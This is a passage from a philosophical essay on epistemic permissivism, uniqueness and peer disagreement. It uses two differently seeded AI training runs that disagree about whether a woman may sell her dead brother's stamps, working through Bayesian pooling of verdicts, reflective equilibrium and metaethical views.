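Titelbaum and Kopec doubt that anyone can defend the general claim about evidence, because for most of history humanity's evidence about the smallest pieces of matter was badly misleading, even for people who reasoned from it perfectly. The more modest claim that most people's evidence does not mislead them on everyday matters is easier to believe, but a similar claim about methods of reasoning is just as easy to believe. Human vision, for example, seems to interpret images on the assumption that light comes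 from above. That assumption is usually true, and natural selection may well explain why human vision relies on it. Several methods could also be about equally reliable overall, with each doing better than the others on some occasions.

Expecting an even split is a mistake. If a jar contains at least one red jellybean and at least one green one, the chance of picking a red one at random depends on what else is in the jar. Similarly, the fact that both verdicts are permissible does not determine how many rational methods lead to each.

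A random draw from mostly reliable methods is itself reliable. Suppose a developer trains 100 runs with different seeds, and 90 of them answer some question correctly. A run picked at random then has a 0.9 chance of being right, even though, as White's argument assumes, its seed has no connection with the correct answer. Chance of this kind may also affect people's verdicts. Weisberg, whom Smith discusses, uses psychological research to argue that people process evidence with an element of randomness, so one person could reach different conclusions from the same evidence on different occasions.

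But runs that are reliable in general may not be reliable on a particular question. If 100 runs split evenly on a yes-or-no question with one true answer, 50 are right, so a run picked at random has a 0.5 chance of being right. In that case, White's comparison with the pills is accurate.

Both situations can arise with the same runs. Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 80 of them, every run gives the right answer, and on the other 20, the runs split evenly. Each run then scores 90% on average, so Run A can reasonably have a confidence of 0.9 in its answer if it doesn't know which kind of question it is answering. If it learns that the question is one of the 20, its confidence should fall to 0.5. It would learn this from any other run's disagreement, because the runs disagree only on those 20 questions.

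Real networks may well resemble the example. Jordan's image classifiers were much more likely to be right about some images than others, so a run's average score was a poor guide to its chance of being right about any one image. Titelbaum and Kopec's reply therefore answers the charge of arbitrariness only for questions that most runs would get right. Nobody knows whether most runs would get the stamps question right, but the only two runs in the example disagree about it, which is some evidence that they would not.

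An uneven split would not settle the matter either. When 80 of 100 runs call the sale wrong, a randomly chosen run has a 0.8 chance of being right if the sale is wrong and 0.2 if it isn't. To know which applies, one needs a reason to think the majority tends to be correct.

### The Reasoning Room

Titelbaum and Kopec use a case called the Reasoning Room to argue that an agent can keep its belief while knowing that someone else in the room has rationally reached the opposite conclusion. In the case, ten people share their evidence, and on each question one of them is wrong, but nobody can predict which one.

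Titelbaum and Kopec argue that each person's method gives her a 90% chance of a true belief, compared with 50% for a pill. She knows for certain that somebody disagrees with her every time, including the nine times in ten when she is right. If she suspended judgment whenever she knew that someone disagreed, she would never believe anything, and would give up a very good method. They add in a note that it would make no difference if somebody had assigned the ten methods at random. Random assignment is very close to training with a random seed.

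If this is correct, Smith is wrong that acknowledged permissive cases are impossible, and so is Stewart Cohen, who holds that merely recognising another rational credence puts pressure on one's own. But your credence should change when you compare answers with someone else in the room. Suppose you believe a claim, pick one of the other nine at random and ask what she thinks. Over 100 questions, you will be right about 90 times. Only one of the nine disagrees with you in each of those cases, so the person you pick will disagree about 10 times. In the 10 or so cases where you are wrong, all nine disagree with you, so the person you pick will too. That makes about 20 disagreements in total, and you will be right in half of them. So if she disagrees, you should move from 0.9 to 0.5. If she agrees, you can be certain, since that happens only when you are in the majority.

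How much a disagreement should lower your confidence depends on how you came to meet the dissenter. If a host searches the room for someone who disagrees with you, the host will always find one, so meeting that person gives you no new evidence and your confidence should stay at 0.9. Similarly, a user who trained a hundred runs and showed Run A the only one that disagreed would give it much weaker grounds for doubt than a user who trained only one other run, which disagreed.

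A defender of uniqueness can dispute the case in two ways. The first is to insist that at most one of the ten methods is rational. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that the example is meant to show what follows if permissivism is true. The second is to say that the ten people have different evidence, because each has noticed what her own reasoning led her to conclude. Titelbaum and Kopec call this a truly bad idea. If the shared evidence counted against a claim and you wrongly judged that it supported the claim, your mistake would become new evidence that made it rational for you to believe the claim. Scientists working alone on the same data would also no longer have the same evidence once they had different thoughts about it, so defenders of uniqueness could no longer expect them to agree.

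The complaint about mistakes is less persuasive when people know their own track records. If a colleague who is right 90% of the time tells you her conclusion, that is good evidence even if she made an error on this occasion. Your own conclusion, with the same record behind it, seems to be evidence too. So a defender of uniqueness can accept what Titelbaum and Kopec recommend at each stage and say that the ten people have different evidence, as if each were reading a different instrument. Smith can then also keep the rule against holding one attitude while judging its rival rational, because the rule applies only to people with the same evidence.

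Smith also argues that permissivism contradicts itself. Suppose two people use different methods that they both know to be reliable, apply them without error to the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Once they tell each other, neither has any reason to think that her method is the one that worked this time, so both should suspend judgment. Permissivism would then allow each to believe what her method recommends and also require her to suspend judgment. Titelbaum and Kopec can avoid the contradiction by replying that the recommendations apply at different times. Each belief was rational until the conversation, which supplied new evidence. But this means that their acknowledged cases last only while the person who disagrees remains anonymous. If Run A learns the verdict of a particular run that is just as reliable, the Reasoning Room provides no defence for keeping its own.

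### Pooling the verdicts of several runs

The room's fixed pattern of nine against one is artificial. A more ordinary model assumes that each run has the same chance of being right and that their errors are independent, meaning that, whatever the true answer is, one run's mistake does not make another run's mistake more likely. Suppose that each run is right with probability 0.7 and that, before hearing from any of them, a user considers it equally likely that the sale is wrong and that it isn't. Each verdict of "wrong" multiplies the odds that the sale is wrong by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3, and each verdict of "permissible" divides them by the same amount. If a runs say "wrong" and b runs say "permissible", the odds are

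(7/3)^(a − b)

If the runs split one to one, the odds are 1, a credence of 0.5. A two-to-one split gives the majority verdict odds of 7/3, a credence of 0.7, and a seven-to-three split gives it odds of about 29.6, a credence of 0.97.

This formula depends only on the difference in votes between the two sides, so a vote of 504 to 500 would also give 0.97. That is absurd, because with a reliability of 0.7, about 700 of the runs should have been on one side. A nearly even split would show that the runs are not 70% reliable on this question.

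Independence is the assumption that fails most badly for Run A and Run B. They learned from the same corpus, using the same design of network. If the corpus leaves out some important consideration about promises to the dead, it leaves it out for every run, and they will tend to make the same mistake. For a simple model of this, suppose that the corpus as a whole favours the true answer on 75% of such questions, and that each run independently follows the corpus 90% of the time. A run is right if it follows a corpus that favours the truth or departs from one that doesn't, so its reliability is

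0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

This is the same reliability as before, but the verdicts now combine very differently:

| Runs saying "wrong" against runs saying "permissible" | Credence that the sale is wrong, if errors are independent | Credence that the sale is wrong, if the runs share a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 against 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 against 0 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
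| 7 against 3 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 10 against 0 | above 0.99 | 0.75 |

With a shared corpus, the credence never rises above 0.75, however many runs agree. Additional runs make it clearer which answer the corpus supports, but they can't show whether the corpus is right. If ten runs agree, and a model trained on an entirely separate corpus with the same reliability also agrees, the odds rise from 3 to 7 and the credence rises to 0.875.

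### Conciliatory and steadfast answers

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are about equally well placed to judge a question. Conciliationists hold that peers who find they disagree should move their credences closer together. Defenders of steadfast views hold that it is sometimes reasonable for peers to keep their original credences. Run A and Run B are very close to being peers because they were trained on the same data.

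If the runs conciliate by giving each other equal weight, both end up at the average of 0.80 and 0.31, which is 0.555. Run A still answers "wrong" if made to choose, though only just, and Run B changes its verdict. Both runs learned from the same corpus, so their odds shouldn't be multiplied as they would be for witnesses who had seen different things. Multiplying them would give a credence of about 0.64, but it would count the corpus twice.

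Thomas Kelly once argued that permissivists have no reason to conciliate. Suppose I have a credence of 0.7, you have a slightly lower one, and each of us has accepted all along that both are perfectly reasonable. Kelly asks why meeting should require either of us to change. One answer comes from the Reasoning Room, where neither person has done anything irrational, but disagreement from a randomly chosen person is evidence that one is in the minority, and the minority there is always wrong. So an agent can have a reason to change its mind without having made a mistake in reasoning. Whether Run A should keep its verdict depends on how probable that verdict is given that Run B disagrees, and this probability does not depend on whether Run B is rational in some further sense.

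The case for keeping a verdict is stronger when the two sides know different things about each other. Simpson thinks that Mars may keep her view, and bet on it, if she knows her own record and has no detailed knowledge of Drew's. She can admit that Drew might be just as good without having to treat Drew as an equal. If she learns that Drew's record matches her own, she has more reason to revise her view, and in at least some such cases she must. A run told only that "another model" disagrees is in the first position, while a run told that the other model differs from it only in seed is close to the second, because all its information about its own training also applies to the other run.

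Some disagreements come from a mistake in applying shared standards, and Titelbaum has argued elsewhere that conciliating is wrong in those cases. On this view, if Run B overlooked something that Run A didn't, Run A need not become less confident just because Run B is usually as reliable. This suits a defender of uniqueness, but only the run that is right can follow the advice correctly, and the mistaken run will think it applies to itself too. Exchanging reasons could help. If Run B's list of considerations never mentions that the brother was relying on the promise, Run A has a specific reason to think Run B made a mistake, and the two are no longer in the same position.

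Smith takes a position between the two camps. Conciliationists hold that disagreement with a peer is enough to create pressure to revise one's belief. Smith holds that this pressure arises only if one believes the peer's view is rational, and that one may reasonably not believe this. But if Run A did believe that the opposing verdict was rational, it would be under pressure to revise its own even if Run B didn't exist. A user who tells both runs that each verdict is equally rational should therefore not expect either run to keep its verdict.

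A user could test whether a real model conciliates for good reasons. A model may retreat from an answer just because someone objects, as some did when researchers appealed to friendship. A rational change should depend on how reliable the other run is. Suppose Run A starts at 0.80 and receives a contrary verdict from a run whose errors are independent of its own. If that run is right half the time, Run A should stay at 0.80. If it is right 70% of the time, Run A should fall to about 0.63, and if it is right 90% of the time, to about 0.31. If Run A moves equally far whatever the reliability figure, it isn't treating the other verdict as evidence.

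## Whether it matters that the verdict is moral

There is no agreed list of correct moral answers to check a model's verdicts against, which might suggest that moral questions leave more room for rational disagreement than factual ones. But philosophers who believe in basic moral truths usually think that these truths, like those of arithmetic, could not have been otherwise, and arithmetic leaves very little room for rational disagreement. Before weighing these points, we need to separate them from the idea that morality itself often permits more than one option.

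### Permissible acts and permissible beliefs

Run B's verdict that the sale is permissible means that the woman may either sell the stamps or keep them. A permissivist who defends both runs claims that both verdicts are rational, which doesn't require both acts to be permissible. If morality permits both acts, Run B's verdict is right and Run A's is wrong, but Run A's may still be rational. Likewise, Run B's verdict may be rational even if morality forbids the sale.

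Some philosophers argue by analogy that if morality can permit more than one action, evidence can probably permit more than one belief. *Permissiveness in Morality and Epistemology* gives reasons to distrust the analogy. In one of its examples, a psychiatrist has time for only one of two patients today. Seeing one would do as much good as seeing the other, so she may see either. In another, a teacher can offer a course in poetry or in piano but not both. Neither course is better, though they are not exactly equally good, and the teacher may offer either.

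These people have a free choice because circumstances rule out something better, such as seeing both patients, but circumstances don't limit beliefs in the same way. Suppose a mother has conclusive evidence that her son committed a serious crime, but loves him too much to believe it. Her belief that he is innocent is still unreasonable, even though she can't help it. Likewise, an agent with evenly balanced evidence can't excuse a belief by saying nothing better was available, since it could in principle have suspended judgment.

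People are also morally permitted not to do the best act when it would require a great sacrifice. A woman who needs her whole month's pay to live on may keep it, even though giving it to a good charity would be morally better. Beliefs seem to differ from acts here too. If a villain threatens to harm a man unless he believes that a fair coin slightly favours heads, the man has a strong reason to acquire that belief, but no better evidence for it than before.

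The paper therefore weakens one argument for views like Jackson's, on which a single agent has several rational options. It doesn't affect the claim that two agents with different standards can rationally disagree, because it covers only one agent's options.

### Two equilibria from one set of cases

A better reason to expect permissive cases in ethics is the way people usually reason about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the dominant method in moral and political philosophy is what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. You start with considered judgments, the ones you make when well informed, calm and without a personal stake. You then look for principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, you revise one or the other, until they all fit together.

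Suppose Run A and Run B use this method on promises, considering the two rules from earlier. Under the release rule, a promise binds until the other person releases you, and under the interest rule, it binds only while some living person has an interest in it. The numbers measure how firmly each run holds its starting judgments, on a scale from 0 to 10. Nobody living has an interest in the promises to the dead.

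| Case | Run A at the start | Run B at the start | Release rule | Interest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise to a living friend who would mind | wrong (9) | wrong (9) | wrong | wrong |
| Publishing a dead friend's letters after promising not to | wrong (8) | wrong (4) | wrong | permissible |
| Remarrying after promising a dying husband not to | permissible (5) | permissible (7) | wrong | permissible |
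| Selling the stamps | no judgment | no judgment | wrong | permissible |

The two runs start with the same three judgments and differ only in how firmly they hold two of them. Neither rule fits all three. A run must change its judgment about remarrying to adopt the release rule, or its judgment about the letters to adopt the interest rule. If each run changes whichever of these it holds less firmly, Run A adopts the release rule and Run B adopts the interest rule. Each then has a rule that fits all its judgments, but the two rules give opposite verdicts on the stamps.

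Rawls would call these narrow equilibria, because the runs have only fitted rules to their initial judgments. A wide equilibrium also considers other principles and the arguments for and against them. For example, one might propose that promises about a dead person's own affairs remain binding, but promises that would govern somebody else's life do not. This rule fits all three starting judgments, so neither run would have to give any of them up, and both would conclude that selling the stamps is wrong. Some disagreements between equilibria will therefore disappear with more thought.

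Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique reflective equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection might affect where she ends up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order of the cases influenced professional philosophers' moral judgments. Reflection and expertise did not reduce the effect.

White concedes that if reflective equilibrium is the final standard of rationality, uniqueness is false. The usual reply is that reaching equilibrium isn't enough. Somebody who starts out certain that random killing is a duty could adjust her other beliefs until they all fit with it, but few people would call the resulting beliefs reasonable. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, also denies that we must regard a belief as justified just because somebody reached it by conscientiously seeking equilibrium. He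 recommends finding where two people's reasoning diverged and asking who made the better decision there.

The reply shows that rationality requires more than equilibrium, but it doesn't show that only one equilibrium is rational. A rule that excludes the defender of random killing might still allow both runs. A defender of uniqueness would have to explain why a firmness of 8 about the letters is more reasonable than a firmness of 4, or the reverse. Scanlon's procedure identifies that difference, which in the example comes from the seed. If neither starting point is better, Scanlon is willing to say that two conflicting views are equally justified.

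All of this applies outside ethics too, since Nelson Goodman used a similar method to justify rules of inductive reasoning. But when two scientists reach different equilibria, they can often find an experiment for which their theories predict different results. If the woman sold the stamps, nothing that happened afterwards would show which run had been right. So different starting points are likely to matter more, and for longer, in ethics than in most of science.

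### If moral truths are necessary

On the usual view, basic moral truths are necessary, which means they could not have been false. The woman might not have made a promise, but on this view, whether a promise like hers binds her in exactly those circumstances could not have been different. Some defenders of uniqueness add that ideally rational thinkers agree about everything that can be known without experience. If basic moral truths can be known that way, no two ideal thinkers would disagree about the stamps, because the question already supplies the relevant facts.

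This argument would make both runs irrational. An ideal thinker would be certain that the sale is wrong or certain that it isn't, so neither 0.80 nor 0.31 could be right. It would also make the corpus irrelevant to the moral part of the question. Let H be the claim that a sale in exactly these circumstances is wrong, and suppose that H is true. To ask how strongly the corpus E supports H, a Bayesian needs

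P(E given not-H) = P(E and not-H) ÷ P(not-H)

An ideal thinker gives not-H a probability of zero from the outset, so the division is impossible. No sermon could raise her confidence in H, since she was already certain of it. All the earlier calculations in which the corpus changes a credence about the stamps apply to a thinker who falls short of this ideal.

All actual thinkers fall short of the ideal. Somebody who can't work out the billionth digit of π seems reasonable in having a credence of 0.1 that it is 7, although the ideal credence is either 0 or 1. If Run A and Run B are similarly unable to work out the moral truth, we want to know which credences are reasonable for thinkers with their limits. One can still argue that only one credence is reasonable for them, but the argument would need more than the fact that moral truths are necessary.

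A truth can also be necessary and yet knowable only through experience. The standard example is that water is H₂O, which chemists had to discover. Agreement among ideal thinkers is also more plausible in arithmetic, where there are proofs, than in ethics, which has no accepted method of proof. A permissivist can therefore accept that moral truths are necessary and deny that reason alone would lead every ideal thinker to them.

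### What the runs disagree about

So far, we have assumed that there is a moral truth about the stamps. Philosophers also disagree about whether there is one, and their theories of what moral claims mean have different consequences for the two runs.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, and the two models' verdicts are conflicting beliefs about the same act, at least one model is mistaken. That model may still be rational if its evidence supports its belief.

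If moral facts have no effects, as many realists think, it is unclear how the training data could be evidence about them. Reports of rain are evidence of rain because rain makes streets wet, and wet streets lead people to report it. On this view, the wrongness of selling a dead man's stamps never caused anyone to write that it was wrong. A realist can answer that numbers have no effects either, and people still discover truths about them by thinking carefully. The training data would then be evidence about morality because many of the people who wrote it thought carefully. But careful thought mostly makes a person's views more coherent, and a coherent set of moral views could be false.

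Calling both runs rational makes this problem worse. If two equally careful thinkers start from the same texts and reach opposite verdicts, careful thought has failed to lead at least one of them to the truth, which gives us reason to ask whether it is any guide to the truth on such questions. *Permissiveness in Morality and Epistemology* sketches one connection between rationality and truth: evidence permits a belief only if it makes the belief more likely true than false from the agent's perspective. Both runs can meet this condition, because Run A is 0.80 confident that the sale is wrong and Run B is 0.69 confident that it isn't. But the condition concerns only how likely a belief seems to the agent. A realist who defends both runs must still explain why what seems likely to a rational agent tends to be true. Defenders of uniqueness who believe in causally inert moral facts must explain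 this too, since a verdict doesn't become more likely to be true just because it is the only one the corpus supports.

Relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only relative to some moral code. If each run judges the sale by its own code, both can be right. But then Run A believes that the sale is wrong by one code, and Run B believes that it is permissible by another. These are different propositions, so the runs don't disagree about either, and the uniqueness thesis allows both beliefs. If the relevant code instead belongs to the woman or her community, the runs disagree about what that code implies, and at most one of them can be right. Being rational would then mean responding well to evidence about the code, and a corpus full of people's moral opinions would be very good evidence. On this version of relativism, the question about the stamps is close to an ordinary question about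 what a group of people accepts, and is no more permissive than other questions of that kind.

Expressivists think that somebody who calls an act wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and does not describe a fact. If Run A disapproves of the sale and Run B tolerates it, neither has misdescribed anything. Many expressivists would still allow Run A to call Run B mistaken, but in doing so Run A would be expressing its disapproval again. A rational attitude, on this view, might be one that is consistent with the agent's other attitudes and that survives learning more facts. Run A and Run B could both meet that standard, so expressivism is the most comfortable of the three theories for somebody who wants to defend both. (Schoenfield's suggestion about what people express when they call a credence rational is a separate one, and a realist about morality could accept it.)

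The figures of 0.80 and 0.31 are harder for an expressivist to interpret. They can't simply measure how strongly each run disapproves, because a person can be certain that arriving late is slightly wrong and unsure whether eating meat is very wrong. An expressivist has to identify one feature of an attitude that represents confidence and another that represents how serious the wrong is. Otherwise, it isn't clear what it would mean for the corpus to support a moral credence of 0.55.

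### Controversy and respect

Guy Axtell defends a permissivism limited to controversial subjects such as morality, politics and religion. He therefore doesn't have to say that rational people could disagree about the boiling point of water. The limit also fits the idea that disagreement in these subjects often comes from starting points that nobody can test separately.

Controversy is only a rough sign that a question is permissive, though, because what matters is why people disagree. People kept arguing about whether smoking causes lung cancer long after the evidence had become one-sided, and slavery was controversial in its day. A question may also be permissive even though hardly anybody has thought about it. The stamps question is probably an example, if any moral question is.

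Permissivism is attractive for controversial subjects partly because it seems to let opponents respect each other, since each can say that the other has made no mistake in reasoning. In *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, Walker (2022) argues that this benefit is smaller than it looks, especially where there are more than two sides. Moral philosophy has many such disputes. In a survey Walker cites, 25.9% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards deontology (which gives duties a central place), 23.6% consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), and 18.2% virtue ethics.

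Walker imagines four political philosophers, each with a rival theory. A cruel god tells them that exactly one theory is true and that all four have reasoned faultlessly. Each must then stake the lives of a quarter of humanity on whether his own theory is true. If all four bet on their own theories, three quarters of humanity will die, but if all four bet against them, only one quarter will. So knowing that he has reasoned faultlessly gives no philosopher a good reason to bet on his own theory.

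Suppose a philosopher believes his theory anyway, with a credence of just 0.52, and divides the rest equally among the other three theories, giving each 0.16. He can call his opponents perfectly rational, but he must also think he is more than three times as likely to be right as any one of them. Walker doubts that this is the kind of respect people hoped to get from permissivism.

As Walker points out, this argument doesn't work against a dispute with two sides. Disagreement from one equally good reasoner may remove Run A's grounds for confidence, but it gives no reason to think the other verdict is more likely. The argument therefore wouldn't apply to Run A and Run B, as long as they disagree only about whether the sale is wrong. It would apply to three runs that disagreed about why, if one concluded that the promise still binds, another that it lapsed when her brother died, and a third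 that it lapsed because nobody is harmed.

Walker also has a way to measure how much freedom a permissivist must allow. Suppose two hikers disagree about who won an election, and each has a credence of 0.51 in a different candidate. These add up to 1.02, which is 0.02 more than a single coherent person could have. Walker expects permissivists to accept that case, but not one in which the excess is 0.7. For Run A and Run B, the sum is 0.80 + 0.69 = 1.49, an excess of 0.49. There is no obvious point at which the excess becomes too large, but defending these two runs requires far more freedom than defending the hikers.

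### Choosing between permitted verdicts

Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) propose in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* that when the evidence permits more than one attitude, practical considerations, including moral ones, can reasonably decide between them. They start with a case like those discussed earlier in connection with attitudes to risk. Two football fans have the same credence of 0.9 that a team will win, but one believes it will and the more cautious one suspends judgment.

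Suppose a stranger says the next train stops at Foxboro. If you are on holiday and don't much care, you may believe it. If your career depends on getting to Foxboro quickly, you ought to suspend judgment and check. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment would say that the higher stakes raise the amount of evidence you need for a justified belief. Quanbeck and Worsnip hold that your evidence permits either attitude in both situations, and that the stakes determine which one you should have, all things considered.

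They apply the same idea to beliefs that would wrong someone. A guest at a wedding sees a Black man in a dinner jacket and knows that most of the waiters are Black and nearly all the other guests are white. The evidence may permit the guest to believe that the man is a waiter, but it also permits him to suspend judgment. Since the belief would wrong the man, the guest should suspend judgment. This answers an objection from Selim Berker, who asks how evidence and practical reasons could be weighed against each other. In cases like these, they don't have to be, because practical reasons only determine which of the attitudes permitted by the evidence a person should take.

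A developer could choose between Run A and Run B in this way only if the corpus permits both verdicts. Quanbeck and Worsnip take no position on whether evidence ever permits both belief and disbelief, and their examples all concern belief and suspension of judgment. If the corpus supports a credence of 0.80 that the sale is wrong, their view might allow a developer to prefer a model that believes this or one that suspends judgment, depending on what is at stake, but it would not support releasing Run B.

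Moral considerations are also awkward tie-breakers when the question is itself moral. A developer might prefer Run A because thinking that the dead brother's wishes no longer count would wrong him. But that assumes the dead can be wronged, which may be where the two runs differ. Considerations that both sides accept are safer, such as the fact that a collection is hard to reassemble once sold.

That fact can settle what to advise even when it leaves open whether the sale is wrong. Suppose that selling wrongly would be three times as bad as keeping the stamps needlessly. If p is the probability that the sale is wrong, a cautious adviser should recommend keeping them whenever 3p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 0.25. Run A's 0.80 and Run B's 0.31 both exceed 0.25, so both runs should advise the woman to keep the stamps. A developer who cares mainly about the consequences of advice could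 train either model to take account of the stakes, and would not need to choose between the models based on their moral opinions.

Developers have to release some model, and choosing which one is a practical decision whether or not permissivism is true. They may have good reasons to prefer the more cautious run, but they may also prefer the verdict that customers like. Quanbeck and Worsnip allow that practical considerations of any kind, even bribes, can in principle count in choosing among permitted attitudes. A verdict chosen for such a reason could still be one that the corpus permits. But if a developer trained 50 runs and released one because its verdict favored the sale, a user who knew this would learn a good deal about the developer from that verdict and very little about whether selling the stamps was right.
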